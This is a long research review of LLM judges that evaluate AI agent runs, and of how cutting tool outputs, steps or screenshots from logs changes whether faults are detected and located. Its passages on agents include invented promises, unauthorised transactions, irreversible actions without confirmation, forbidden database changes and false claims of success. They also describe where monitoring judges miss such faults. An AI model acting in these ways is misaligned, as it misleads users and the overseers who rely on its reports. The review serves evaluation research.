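Ordinary code can catch many of the planted faults when the log is structured. A checker with eight fixed rules and no language model flagged every fault of four types and none of the 100 clean runs. It missed every wrong-tool fault because no rule checked the order of the tools, and every invented promise because no rule checked the reply. A ninth rule that enforced the script's order caught all the wrong-tool faults, but it also flagged 27 of 47 acceptable runs by a live agent that tended to escalate twice or without an eligibility check.

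The step-checking judge's input contained everything needed to catch the invented promises. Each promise was one of four fixed sentences: a replacement is on its way, the agent has cancelled a linked subscription, the customer's account has a €10 voucher, or a courier will collect the item tomorrow. The judge caught the voucher promise 8 times out of 8 and the other three once in 42 times combined. In one run, the reply claimed a subscription cancellation that no tool output mentions, and the judge approved all six steps and passed the run with a stated confidence of 0.92. The judge's written reasoning discusses the reply in at least 39 of the 41 misses, and in 11 of them it mentions the invented sentence and accepts it.

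The outcome-only judge's discrimination on these faults was +0.16 and the step-checking judge's was +0.18, so seeing the full log made little difference here. A majority vote over three sampled verdicts tripled the cost without helping, because in most of the misses none of the three samples had flagged the run. A separate check of the reply against the tool outputs might do better, but Mohammadi didn't test one.

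### How much of the loss comes from the prompt

Mohammadi published predictions, then reran the 14B model on all four combinations of view and instruction to separate their effects. These runs included the 41 clean parents missing from the first experiment, so every fault had a judged parent.

| View | Instruction | Clean runs flagged | Paired, reply unchanged | Paired, reply changed | Paired, all faults |
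|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request and reply | Judge the reply | 22.7% | 0 | +0.46 | +0.15 |
| Request and reply | Check each step | 15.6% | −0.01 | +0.49 | +0.16 |
| All steps | Judge the reply | 0% | +0.69 | +0.60 | +0.66 |
| All steps | Check each step | 0% | +1.00 | +0.53 | +0.84 |

Replacing the step-checking judge with the outcome-only one changes both the instruction and what the judge sees, and discrimination falls by 0.69, from +0.84 to +0.15. A judge that reads all the steps but is asked only about the reply scores +0.66. Changing the instruction therefore lowers discrimination by 0.18, about a quarter of the drop, and then removing the steps lowers it by another 0.51. The split depends on which instruction is held fixed. If both judges are told to check each step, removing the steps lowers discrimination by 0.68, because that instruction is of almost no use without the steps.

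The judge that saw the steps but was asked only whether the reply resolved the request flagged all 100 refunds that had skipped the check or paid the wrong amount. It flagged only 32 of the 50 invented arguments and 6 of the 50 wrong tools. These two faults always leave the customer with the right result, so the judge had some reason to pass them, but the label counts each pass as a miss. Part of the apparent loss of accuracy therefore comes from changing what counts as a failure, and a team comparing a cut log with a full one needs to ask the judge the same question about both.

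Asking the judge about the reply may help with faults in the reply. On invented promises, the full-view judge scored +0.26 when asked about the reply and +0.18 when told to check each step, although the confidence interval for the difference extends down to zero.

### The same comparison on medical records

*Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (Ghafouri, 2026) applies the paired design to agents that look up patient data and place orders on a test health-record server. The 193 clean parents had passed both the benchmark's own grader and a stricter rule-based checker. Real agents produced 137 of them and scripts produced the other 56. The 416 planted errors include actions on the wrong patient, doses ten times too high or too low, and skipped laboratory checks. If the final answer mentioned a value that the error altered, the answer was changed to match. Six open-weight models judged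 every run, and the table shows their pooled results.

| View | Instruction | Clean runs flagged | Paired, answer unchanged | Paired, answer changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task and answer | Overall verdict | 56% | −0.01 | +0.01 |
| Task and answer | Check each step | 54% | −0.01 | 0.00 |
| Full log | Overall verdict | 8% | +0.80 | +0.69 |
| Full log | Check each step | 6% | +0.81 | +0.59 |
| Full log | Safety checklist | 6% | +0.83 | +0.65 |

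With only the task and the answer, the judges detected nothing, even when the fault had changed the answer. The outcome-only judge did better on the support desk, scoring +0.41 on changed replies, mostly because an early stop leaves a visibly unfinished reply. A wrong laboratory value looks just like a right one to a judge that can't see the record. Even when a fault appears in what the judge sees, the judge therefore needs something to check it against. Showing the judges tool calls without the server's responses gave an intermediate result, about +0.49 on unchanged answers.

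When judges saw the full log, telling them to check each step made almost no difference on unchanged answers, unlike in Mohammadi's experiment. This is probably because Ghafouri's overall question asks whether the agent completed the task correctly and safely, which covers its conduct as well as its answer. If so, judges lose accuracy when the question is limited to the reply, and don't particularly need instructions to check each step. On changed answers, that instruction lowered discrimination from +0.69 to +0.59. The result on invented promises went in the same direction but is based on less data.

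The study also shows that a miss rate can be misleading. For the 12 errors with the highest potential harm, the judges asked for an overall verdict missed 11% when they saw only the answer and 8% when they saw the full log. The rates are close only because the answer-only judges flagged more than half of everything they judged.

### Small judges and the full log

Mohammadi's smaller judge, Llama 3.1 8B, which flagged nearly every full transcript, flagged all 100 clean runs and had a paired discrimination of −0.012. Its F1, a common score that combines recall with the share of flags that are correct, was 0.852, about what a judge would get on this set by flagging everything. It named the planted step in 222 of its 297 detections, so the location it reported depended on the log even though its decision to flag did not.

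Length can't explain the 8B judge's failure, because its prompts averaged about 950 tokens, instructions included. Its small size alone probably doesn't explain it either. One of Ghafouri's six judges was Qwen3 8B, and if it had flagged every clean run, the pooled false-alarm rate with the full log would have been at least 17%, compared with the 6% to 8% observed. The failure therefore seems specific to one model with one prompt. A team that wants to use a small judge should first test it on transcripts known to be clean, whichever view it gets. Mohammadi did not try the 8B judge on the shorter view, so the study can't show whether that would have helped.

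A narrower view does seem to help some judges. *Time to REFLECT* (Wang, He et al., 2026) used a model to rewrite one step in research agents' traces so that it contained a specific failure, and two annotators verified each pair. The judge scored the original and altered traces separately, and succeeded only if the original scored higher. With a scoring rubric and the whole trace, Qwen3-8B succeeded on 0.7% of the pairs with a fault in the agent's reasoning, Gemini 3.1 Pro on 24.1% and GPT-5.4 on 37.1%. When each judge instead received the question, the steps so far and the step to score, the rates were 20.0%, 55.4% and 55.7%.

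Not all of that gain comes from removing text. The judge saw only the altered step, so it no longer had to find it. A tie counted as a failure, and one altered step in a long trace may not change a whole-number score from 1 to 5. The two prompts also covered different qualities. A team using this method in production would have to score every step, with a chance of a false alarm at each. Reading the whole trace was better for some faults that depend on context, such as when an agent reflects on the results so far and summarises them without noticing what is missing.

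Access to the log isn't enough for more elaborate judges either. Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence-First Agentic Verification*, paired 637 faulty personal-assistant runs with clean controls. Many of the faults were visible only in the log, so they tested two rival judges both with and without it. Their own system queries the log and the final state of the environment, and verifies each claim against its source. It flagged 97% of the faulty runs and 2% of the controls. The rivals did worse even with the full log. The same group built both the winning system and the test, so the ranking needs independent confirmation.

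### How far the results carry

The support-desk study has exact labels and true pairing, but it tested the effect of missing evidence, not of long logs. The step-checking judge's whole prompt averaged about 1,000 tokens, while the median research-agent transcript in Guo's collection exceeds 110,000. A judge reading a log that long might miss faults that the 14B model found easily in six-step logs. If so, the measured loss from cutting the log would be smaller.

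The faults are also simpler than real ones. Each run contains a single error, whereas real agents often make one mistake that leads to others. In 75 runs, the final reply kept from the clean parent contradicts the refund, which gives the step-checking judge an extra clue. All the numbers come from one simulated desk. *BabelJudge* (KC, 2026) supplies nine ready-made faults for agent runs and two ways of rendering them, but reports results only for judges of ordinary text responses.

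Both models date from 2024, and newer ones may handle missing evidence differently. Xia, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Judge See What the Evaluation Requires?*, found a bug in the software that prepared real agent runs for judging. It dropped every structured tool call, which left 53 of the 60 judged steps blank. Humans had labeled 30 of the 60 steps as errors. Reading each run up to the step it was judging, GPT-5.6 Luna flagged 22 of the 30 errors and 23 of the 30 correct steps. With the calls restored, it flagged 20 errors and only 7 correct steps. With the calls missing, Claude Opus 5 mostly answered that it could not decide, and it flagged 2 errors and no correct steps. With them restored, it flagged 20 errors and 2 correct steps. Mohammadi's judges did not have the option of answering that they could not decide. The sample is small and the judges differed in set-up as well as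 model, but current models can evidently still reach high recall without seeing the evidence.

The mix of faults, which Mohammadi chose, matters most to anyone applying the +0.163 and +0.829 to their own agent. On the 60 live episodes, where the automatic checker found only early stops, the reply-only judge flagged 11 of the 13 faulty runs and 18 of the other 47, while the step-checking judge flagged 6 of the 13 and 4 of the 47. The gap between the two flag rates is 0.46 for the reply-only judge and 0.38 for the step-checking one, so the order reverses. Thirteen faulty runs are too few to establish a reversal, and the same model acted as both agent and judge. But in all seven faulty runs that the step-checking judge missed, the agent stopped after looking up the order and wrote a reply that read like a resolution, a kind of failure that the fault injector never produced.

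## Removing tool results and other fields from the trace

The outcome-only view that Mohammadi tested on planted faults removes every step of a run. A log can also keep every step but omit some of its fields. For example, it might record a tool call's arguments and status but not what the tool returned. Omitting fields this way can make it much harder for a judge to locate the origin of a failure, even if it has little effect on whether the judge detects the failure.

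### A benchmark that varies only the fields

*TelemetrySuffBench*, by Zhu and Pu, separately measures failure detection and how well the failure's origin step is located, using the same runs for both. A generator produces 312 traces of a simulated agent pipeline that must update one record (a ticket, document or order) and then verify the result. Of these, 96 are clean and 216 each contain one planted fault.

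The fault takes several steps to show. Each trace includes a registry, a list that matches short references, such as an alias or a version label, to records. In a faulty run, one of the pipeline's nine components, such as the planner or the memory, picks a valid reference to the wrong record. A later step looks up the reference, a tool updates the wrong record without an error, and a final verifier finds that the result does not match the expected one. The judge has to name the step where the wrong reference entered the run. The faulty traces come in 108 pairs. The two traces in each pair have the same task and fail in the same way, and differ only in which component picked the wrong reference.

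Zhu and Pu sort the contents of a trace into seven groups of fields:

| Group | What it contains |
|---|---|
| Identity | Who acted and in what role, the type of event, the tool's name |
| Decision content | The reference that the component selected, and its kind |
| Provenance | The registry, and documents the agent retrieved |
| Propagation | Links between events, such as which event a memory came from |
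| Tool and state | Inputs and outputs, tool arguments and results, retrieval queries, memory operations |
| Verifier evidence | The expected and the actual target of the update |
| Terminal status | Each event's status and any exception text |

Five frontier models judged every trace in six views. The full view contains everything except the labels. The "Metadata" view keeps event types, statuses, tool names, tool arguments and the links between events, but drops tool results and exceptions. Two more views keep only the fields that fit OpenTelemetry and OpenInference, public conventions for recording what software and AI applications do. A structural view keeps identifiers, types, statuses and links. A content-redacted view keeps the same structure but replaces the text of inputs, outputs, retrieved documents and memories with a placeholder.

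### Failures that judges detect but cannot locate

| View | Detection F1, range over five models | Correct origin step, range over five models |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 99.3% to 100% | 33.8% to 97.2% |
| Metadata, OpenTelemetry, OpenInference | 99.5% to 100% | 0.5% at most |
| Structural | 82.7% to 100% | 0% |
| Content-redacted | 78.9% to 100% | 0.5% at most |

With the Metadata view, the models detected failures as well as they did with the full trace, but they almost never found the origin. With the full trace, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 each named the right step for 97.2% of the faults, and even Qwen 3.7 Max, the weakest of the five models, did so for 33.8%. With the Metadata view, the models named the update of the wrong record, the clearest symptom left in the trace, in 97.9% of their answers.

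Judges can still detect faults in these views because all of them keep the status field. In a faulty run, the verifier fails at the end and its status records the failure, so a judge can detect the fault from that field alone. The baseline F1 is also high because 216 of the 312 traces are faulty. A judge that flagged every trace would have a precision of 69%, a recall of 100% and an F1 of 82%. The lowest scores on the structural and content-redacted views are about equal to this baseline or below it.

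A team can't expect near-perfect detection from a Metadata view if its agent's failures leave no error status. Skipped eligibility checks left no error status on Mohammadi's support desk, and Phan and colleagues found none in many failed runs with their status rules.

The Metadata view removes tool results along with the reference that the component selected and the registry needed to interpret it. In an ordinary transcript, a choice like this would usually appear in the agent's reasoning or in a tool call, and output removal keeps both the reasoning and the calls. The fall to 0.5% is therefore not an estimate of what a judge loses when only tool outputs are removed.

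### Which fields carry the origin

To find out which fields matter, Zhu and Pu removed the seven groups one at a time from 144 of the faulty traces and 72 clean ones. The table gives the share of faults for which each model named the right step.

| Model | All fields | Without decision content | Without provenance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 100% | 0% | 31% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 99% | 0% | 66% |
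| GPT-5.5 | 93% | 0% | 31% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 89% | 0% | 9% |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | 40% | 0% | 21% |

Removing the decision content makes the two traces in each pair identical, so no judge could name the right step more than half the time. The models scored well below that limit because 98.1% of their answers named the step that looked up the reference, which is never the origin of the fault. They could still classify the type of fault to some extent, with F1 scores between 40.0% and 88.1%.

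Tool inputs and state transitions mattered much less. Without them, origin accuracy was between 81.2% and 100%, and four of the five models did at least as well as with the full trace. Qwen 3.7 Max more than doubled its score. Removing the links between events, the verifier evidence or the terminal status gave mixed results, sometimes better than with the full trace. Zhu and Pu suggest that extra detail about the later steps can draw a model toward a later event. When they kept only the later evidence (tool and state fields, verifier evidence and status), no model located any origins.

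A selective cut can therefore work better than the full trace. Given only identity, decision content, provenance and verifier evidence, every model named the right step for at least 86.1% of the faults, compared with 40% for the weakest model on the full trace. Without identity, the rate was between 5.6% and 61.8%, because the decision was no longer linked to an actor or event.

The seven groups in these figures don't match the parts of an ordinary log, so the results don't show that tool outputs are dispensable. Documents the agent retrieved count as provenance here, and values the verifier returned count as verifier evidence, although both would be tool outputs in most transcripts. Removing all tool outputs would be closer to the "without provenance" column, where four of five models fell to 31% or below. The group that did little harm when removed also contains tool arguments, which output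 removal keeps.

The main pattern held in two further tests. On 216 new traces from the same generator, accuracy with all fields changed by at most 4.9 points, and accuracy without decision content stayed at zero. Zhu and Pu also built a small set with a different fault, in which one component accepts evidence that it should have reconciled first. GPT-5.6 Sol located 92.0% of those 25 faults with all fields and none without the decision content, while its detection accuracy remained 96.7%. Both mechanisms are synthetic and store the decisive choice in a separate field, whereas in a real log that choice may appear only in passing or not at all.

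### Answers the evidence cannot support

Zhu and Pu also tested whether models report that a trace doesn't identify the origin. They showed the models pairs of traces that had different origins but were identical after the cut, and instructed them to answer "insufficient evidence" when a trace did not support a single origin. Any step a model named was unsupported, even if it matched one of the two labels.

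The sparse version keeps as few fields as possible, and the rich version keeps as many as possible while the two traces remain identical. None of the five models named an origin with the sparse version, but two named one every time with the rich version. The table also includes a second instruction, which told the models to eliminate the alternative origins before answering, and shows how often models declined to answer on traces that did identify the origin.

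| Model | Unsupported origin, standard instruction | Unsupported origin, elimination instruction | Needless refusal, standard | Needless refusal, elimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 12.5% | 0% | 0% | 0.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.4% | 13.9% | 24.3% | 34.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 87.5% | 38.9% | 3.5% | 7.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |

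The elimination instruction helped three models, but GPT-5.6 Sol then refused a third of the traces it could have answered, so telling a judge that it may abstain does not reliably make up for missing parts of the log.

Every model evidently treated the sparse version, which lacked most of the trace's content, as incomplete. When the rich version lacked only the decisive field, most models answered as if they had a full record of the run. This difference matters for anyone who removes a few fields and leaves the rest in place.

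### Natural failures in multi-agent systems

The nearest comparison for failures that agents produced themselves comes from Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), whose *Seeing the Whole Elephant* introduces the TraceElephant benchmark. They ran three agent systems on public question-answering, web and software tasks and kept the 220 runs that failed. A program placed between the agents and the language model recorded every request and every response. Three annotators then labeled the responsible component and the decisive step for each failure.

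Their decisive step is the earliest point at which failure becomes inevitable, which isn't always where the mistake first appears. If one agent invents a fact and a later verifier has the job of catching it, the decisive step is the verifier's. Annotators found this hard to apply. When they labeled independently in the first round, Krippendorff's alpha (a measure of agreement beyond chance, where 1 is perfect) was 0.72 for the component and 0.64 for the step. They settled the uncertain cases by discussion.

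Chen and colleagues then removed two kinds of information, metadata and inputs. Metadata here means the task instruction, the agents' configuration and the system's architecture, and has little in common with the Metadata view above. Inputs are everything an agent received at a step, including messages from other agents and context that the system assembled. Every view kept the agents' responses and tool logs. The judge, GPT-4o, either read the trace in one go or opened parts of it with tools.

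| Fields given | Component, one reading | Step, one reading | Component, with tools | Step, with tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 62% | 28% | 66% | 30% |
| No metadata | 55% | 21% | 57% | 23% |
| No inputs | 54% | 18% | 56% | 19% |
| Neither | 51% | 16% | 54% | 17% |

Removing both the metadata and the inputs lowered the score of the judge that read the trace in one go by 11 points on the component and 12 on the step. Letting the judge open the trace with tools didn't reduce the loss. The losses from removing each kind of field separately add up to more than the loss from removing both, probably because the fields overlap. For example, the task instruction appears in the metadata and usually in the inputs too.

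Chen and colleagues report that full traces improve accuracy by up to 76%, from 17% to 30%. Measured against the full-trace accuracy, the same 13-point difference is a 43% loss. Accuracy falls proportionally more for locating the step than for naming the component, which fits Zhu and Pu's finding that detailed diagnosis degrades first.

Inputs matter because the same output can come from different mistakes. An agent may have received wrong information from another agent and used it faithfully, or received the right information and ignored it. A multi-agent transcript that records only outputs shows the order in which agents acted but not what information each one had, so it can look complete even though part of the run is missing. Chen and colleagues looked at 184 failures in an older benchmark, Who&When, whose logs contain only outputs, and judged that in at least 21% of them a developer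 could not reliably attribute the failure.

Two features of the experiment limit how well its results apply to a production judge. The judge had the correct answer to each task, or the test results for software tasks. Without these, its accuracy on the full trace fell from 62% to 58% for identifying the faulty component and from 28% to 23% for identifying the faulty step. All the runs had also failed, so the experiment measured only how well the judge located errors, not how often it would blame a correct run.

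Even with the full trace, the judge missed most decisive steps, and early ones were the hardest to find. On runs from Magentic-One, in which a central orchestrator directs specialised agents, step accuracy was 8% when the failure lay in the first third of the run, 19% in the middle and 52% in the last third. Chen and colleagues think that an early planning error may become visible only once later work fails.

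Zhu and Pu reran their own comparison on 218 of these traces with the same five models. With full content, the models named the decisive step in 9.6% to 24.3% of runs and the right component in 16.1% to 41.7%. With the content redacted, all five scored zero on both. A large loss is expected because redaction removes almost all the text, but the zero on components is surprising because a judge that always blamed the orchestrator would have been right some of the time. The models probably declined to answer or gave invalid answers, both of which count as wrong.

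The newer models scored lower with full content than GPT-4o did in the original study, possibly because Zhu and Pu cut the middle out of every request to shorten it to 3,000 characters, so even their "full" view was clipped. The effect of the clipping can't be isolated, because the two studies also used different prompts and Zhu and Pu may not have supplied the correct answers.

### Evidence that does not help

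If judges miss faults because evidence is missing, restoring it should help. *Claw-Eval* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tried giving a judge more than the transcript. It presents 300 agent tasks with an automatic grader that combines fixed rules with a language model. The rules check the agent's tool calls, and each simulated service's own log of the requests it receives, for forbidden actions such as emailing someone the task never authorised.

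Ye and colleagues used Gemini 3 Flash as the only judge of more than 2,000 transcripts from five agents. The input included every tool call and the grader's source code. The judge missed 12 of the 27 safety violations that the combined grader had found, and 15 of 118 failures to recover from service errors. When they added the complete server logs to the same input, the judge missed the same 12 safety violations and 16 of the 118 recovery failures. It also falsely flagged 2 of 50 clean runs, compared with none before.

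Two annotators reviewed the 12 missed safety cases without knowing which system had flagged them, and agreed with the combined grader on all 12. In some of these runs the agent took an irreversible action before getting confirmation, and in others it made an unauthorised transaction. The annotators also agreed with the combined grader on 13 of the 15 recovery failures. When Ye and colleagues extended the transcript-only test to all 14 agents, the judge missed 37 of 96 safety violations, or 38.5%.

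Ye and colleagues say their judge could not see the trajectory, but it had the entire conversation, so its 44% miss rate (12 of 27) doesn't measure how much a judge would miss if it saw only the outcome. The test that added server logs doesn't show that logs are useless to a judge, because these logs mostly repeated calls already in the transcript and made the input longer. As with the invented promises on the support desk, the judge had the evidence, here both the rule and the offending call, and still passed the run. Ordinary code that matched the two worked better. The study used one fairly small judge, and a stronger one might have made use of the extra records.

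Im (2026), in *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, found a similar limit on customer-service runs. Human annotators confirmed 11 episodes in which the agent made a database change that the policy forbade, such as cancelling an ineligible reservation. The judge passed 10 or 11 of them, whether or not it had the policy document and whether or not the transcript was shortened. A stronger judge passed 6 without the policy document. With the document, it caught all 11 but also failed most of the correct episodes.

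A rule that made no model call also caught all 11. It only compared whether the task required a database change with whether one had occurred. This comparison requires a specification of the right outcome in advance, which a benchmark can supply but a deployed service usually can't.

Missing fields also caused false alarms in Im's study. Some of the agents worked behind gates, which are checks that run before the agent writes to the database. The gates read a digest of the evidence instead of the whole log, and in the episodes Im traced, the digest had dropped the order's status and the fact that the customer had been authenticated. The gates then rejected valid requests. A shortened log can thus make a correct run look unjustified, and recall alone doesn't measure this kind of error.

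### Small losses and surface cues

If removing a field barely changes a judge's accuracy, the field may be unnecessary for judging agents, or the judge may be able to solve the benchmark without reading the run properly. Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, tested for the second possibility in three benchmarks that ask a judge which step or agent caused a failure. They gave simple predictors only part of each trace, such as the text of one step at a time, and compared them with GPT-4.1.

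Who&When Pro is a benchmark that injects an error at one step of a real agent's run. One of its systems, a text-game agent, has 311 runs of 30 steps each. A word-frequency classifier that scored each step separately, without seeing the task or any other step, picked the faulty step in all 311 runs. GPT-4.1 read the whole trace and found it in 58.8%. This 41-point gap is weak evidence that removing the other 29 steps would help a judge, because the classifier had learned from labeled runs of other tasks in the same benchmark, and injected errors seem to have a recognizable style. In a second system with 3,276 runs, the same method found 95.2% of the faulty steps from the agent's reasoning alone.

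The injection left another clue in the text-game runs. The agent's reasoning stopped at the faulty step, so naming the last step with any reasoning was right 310 times out of 311. Two small judges that Xu and Gao fine-tuned on these labels scored between 99.7% and 100%. When Xu and Gao added plausible reasoning to the later steps and left the error unchanged, those judges lost between 31 and 99 points. Judges not trained on the labels lost at most 9 points. A team that trains a small judge on such data and tests its cuts to the trace on the same data could find almost no loss and still have a judge that fails on real runs.

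Surface cues can also inflate the measured loss of accuracy from a cut. Removing the agent's reasoning from the text-game traces lowered the accuracy of GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 5 and o3 by 42 to 46 points. But the injected error is written into the reasoning, so the cut removed the error too. The drop would probably have been smaller if the error had been in a tool argument or a misread output.

AFTraj mixes injected errors with failures that agents made on their own. A classifier that read only the current turn and GPT-4.1, which read everything up to that turn, were each right on 82 of 163 failures, but only 36 of those were the same failures. The classifier did better on injected errors (65.7% against 48.1%) and much worse on natural failures (20.0% against 54.5%). The overall scores are equal only because about two thirds of the test set is injected. A study that compared a one-turn view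 with a full log on this set and reported only overall accuracy would find no loss, although the one-turn view misses many more of the failures that agents actually produce. Part of the difference may reflect subject matter, since all the coding failures in the set are injected.

The choice of score can also hide a loss. On Aegis, where the judge names the faulty agents, blaming every agent in the conversation gave a micro-F1 (F1 pooled over all the agents) of 49.2%, compared with 50.0% for GPT-4.1. But blaming every agent identified exactly the faulty agents 1.5% of the time, compared with 20.7% for GPT-4.1.

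Xu and Gao did not audit TelemetrySuffBench or TraceElephant, but their question applies to both. Detection on TelemetrySuffBench stays near-perfect from restricted views, but this small loss is suspect because one status field reveals the answer. Its location scores are more reliable, because the origins are spread evenly over nine components and always naming the lookup, the symptom or the final failure scores zero. Location scores also fell heavily without provenance, which suggests that most models compared the chosen reference with the registry. However, GPT-5.6 Sol still found 66% of the origins without provenance, so some faulty steps may stand out for other reasons.

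TraceElephant's failures arose naturally, so a judge can't identify them from injected wording. In two of its three systems, however, decisive steps cluster early in the run, so a judge might guess them from position without reading closely. Comparison with a baseline that uses position alone would show how much of the 16% step accuracy left after the cut reflects evidence in the trace.

Xu and Gao's most useful measure for testing a cut on a benchmark is accuracy on the runs that a cue-based predictor gets wrong. On AFTraj, GPT-4.1 found 46 of the 81 failures that the one-turn classifier missed. If a judge is as accurate on such cases with the cut log as with the full one, that is much better evidence that the cut is harmless than an unchanged overall score.

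### Clipping outputs to different lengths

None of these experiments shows how many characters of each tool output to keep, a practical question for many teams. No published experiment appears to run the same judge on the same transcripts with tool outputs clipped to each of several lengths.

Im's comparison comes closest, because it gave a judge the same episodes with and without truncation. The judge passed almost all the forbidden database changes either way. But the comparison tested only one set of truncation limits, on 11 episodes that the judge was already getting wrong, so accuracy had little room to fall. Truncation could still reduce accuracy on runs that the judge grades well with the full log.

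Phan and colleagues fit each trace into a budget of 50,000 characters and report better results than AgentRx, a multi-call pipeline. With GPT-5-mini as the judge in both systems, their method placed a reported failure within three steps of the human annotation for 64 of 77 failures on one dataset, while AgentRx did so for 35. The systems also differ in their prompts, number of calls and output format, and Phan and colleagues don't test their judge on uncut traces. On their other dataset, the average trace was 35,870 characters, so many of those traces would have fitted within the budget uncut.

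A proper test would also need to measure more than average accuracy. When most outputs are short, as in the *TurnCost* runs, clipping changes few of them, so average accuracy could barely change even if the judge missed nearly every failure whose evidence is deep inside a long output.

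## Web and computer-use runs compared with human verdicts

Runs of agents that operate websites and desktop software provide a different kind of evidence from planted faults. Researchers have collected hundreds of these runs, asked people to judge each one, and then given a language-model judge several versions of the same runs. The tool output is usually a screenshot after each action, so a full log can hold a hundred images or more. Shortening the log therefore means choosing which images the judge sees and whether to replace them with text.

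Human labels show a cut's net effect on ordinary runs, which is the number of judging errors it adds minus the number it removes. A label of success or failure doesn't record what the agent did wrong, so these studies can't show which of the agent's mistakes a cut hid unless the reviewers also labelled the type of error.

### The last screenshots of short runs

*WebVoyager* (He, Yao and colleagues, 2024) reports an early test of this kind. Its agent did everyday tasks on 15 live websites, such as finding the price of a protection plan, and had to finish within 15 steps. Three annotators judged 300 of the runs from all the screenshots and actions, and settled their disagreements. GPT-4V, an OpenAI model from 2023 that reads images, judged the same runs from the task, the agent's answer and the last k screenshots.

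| Screenshots shown | Runs the judge passed | Agreement with people | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last 1 | 47.7% | 75.3% | 0.51 |
| Last 2 | 55.3% | 79.7% | 0.59 |
| Last 3 | 54.3% | 81.3% | 0.62 |
| All | 58.3% | 85.3% | 0.70 |

The table also shows that the judge made more errors with fewer screenshots because it rejected more successful runs. With all the screenshots, it passed 175 of the 300 runs and disagreed with people on 44. With only the last screenshot, it passed 143 and disagreed on 74, so it must have rejected 31 more successful runs and passed 1 fewer failed run. The same calculation for the last three screenshots gives 12 more rejected successes and no change in the number of failed runs passed.

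On these runs, the tail-only cut made the judge too strict on balance, probably because the answer often depended on a page the agent had visited earlier and GPT-4V would not pass an answer whose support was missing from its input. The counts are net figures, so the cut may also have hidden some failures while exposing others.

The annotators' agreement before discussion was 0.7 on Fleiss's kappa, a version of the measure for more than two raters, so GPT-4V with all the screenshots agreed with people about as well as they agreed with each other. The choice of judge affected agreement about as much as removing screenshots did. With all the screenshots, kappa was 0.72 for GPT-4o and 0.60 for Claude 3 Opus, a difference of 0.12. Keeping only the last three screenshots lowered GPT-4V's kappa by 0.08.

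### Longer runs and selected screenshots

A 15-step limit keeps the full log short. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025) tested judges on longer runs in *An Illusion of Progress?*. They ran six agents on Online-Mind2Web, their set of 300 tasks on 136 live websites. At least two annotators labelled every run from the task, the actions and the screenshots, and a third resolved conflicts. One of the agents, OpenAI's Operator, often produced more than 100 screenshots in a run.

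Xue and colleagues compared judges that read different parts of a run. Autonomous Evaluation reads the final screenshot and the list of actions. WebVoyager's judge reads all the screenshots and the agent's final reply, but not the actions. Their own method, WebJudge, reads a selection of screenshots and the list of actions. The table gives the share of runs on which each judge agreed with people.

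| View | GPT-4o, average | o4-mini, average | GPT-4o, Operator only | o4-mini, Operator only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final screenshot and actions | 79.4% | 79.5% | 71.7% | 73.3% |
| All screenshots and final reply | 73.9% | 78.7% | 76.7% | 78.3% |
| Selected screenshots and actions | 83.6% | 85.7% | 81.8% | 83.7% |

The averages for all screenshots cover five agents, because the sixth, SeeAct, doesn't return a final reply.

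The final-screenshot judge did nearly as well as WebJudge on some agents with shorter runs. With GPT-4o, it agreed with people on 84.7% of SeeAct's runs and 85.0% of Agent-E's, compared with 86.7% and 86.0% for WebJudge. Xue and colleagues had capped both agents at 25 steps. On Operator's runs, the gap was about 10 percentage points with either judge model.

Agreement with human verdicts fell as Operator's runs got longer, both when the judge saw only the final screenshot and when it saw all of them. The final screenshot leaves out the intermediate steps, where Operator makes many of its mistakes. Wrong or missing filters and sorting made up 57.7% of its errors, and the last page may not show them. The full set of screenshots includes those steps but overloads the judge with tokens. WebJudge's agreement stayed fairly high for runs of up to 80 steps.

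Short and long runs differ in more than length, however. Operator's failed runs took nearly twice as many steps as its successful ones, so the longer runs probably include more failures and harder tasks. The all-screenshots judge also read the agent's final reply. Xue and colleagues name false claims in those replies as a main cause of the judge's low agreement, because the claims led it to pass failed runs. The number of images therefore can't be the only cause of that low agreement.

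WebJudge chooses its screenshots in three steps:

1. A model reads the task and lists its key points, such as a location and a minimum rating for a restaurant search. The prompt forbids adding requirements that the task doesn't state.
2. The model describes each screenshot separately and scores it from 1 to 5 for how much it shows of the steps needed to complete the task. WebJudge keeps screenshots that score 3 or more.
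3. The judge reads the task, the key points, the kept screenshots with the reasons for keeping them, and the full list of actions, and returns success or failure.

Unlike a cut by position, this method has a model look at every screenshot before discarding any. The selection is still biased because screenshots are scored on progress toward the task, so one showing something the user never requested, such as a deleted file, would probably score low. The complete list of actions partly makes up for this, as the remaining calls do when outputs are removed.

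Scoring every screenshot also takes one model call per image. Xue and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model to do this step, leaving two calls to a large model per run. Agreement with human verdicts averaged 87.0%, and ranged from 84.3% to 87.3% on the three agents whose runs the small model hadn't trained on.

### When most runs fail

*WebRetriever* (Dong, Fu and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison with newer agents and a newer judge, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, on tasks from 800 websites. It added a judge called NavEval, which reads the final screenshot and the actions, as Autonomous Evaluation does, plus the page addresses and the browser's network requests. Fixed rules discard random or irrelevant fields and requests to other sites, and standardize the rest. The comparison also includes AgentTrek's judge, which relies on the agent's actions and reasoning.

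| Judge | What distinguishes its view | Agreement, GPT-4o | Agreement, Claude 4.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentTrek | Agent's reasoning | 55.5% | 62.7% |
| Autonomous Evaluation | Final screenshot only | 66.9% | 75.9% |
| WebVoyager | All screenshots | 65.2% | 77.1% |
| WebJudge | Selected screenshots | 71.2% | 81.0% |
| NavEval | Final screenshot and network requests | Not tested | 91.2% |

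With Claude 4.5 Sonnet as the judge, agreement with human verdicts varied by 28.5 points depending on which view of the run it saw. Showing all the screenshots instead of only the last one made almost no difference with either model.

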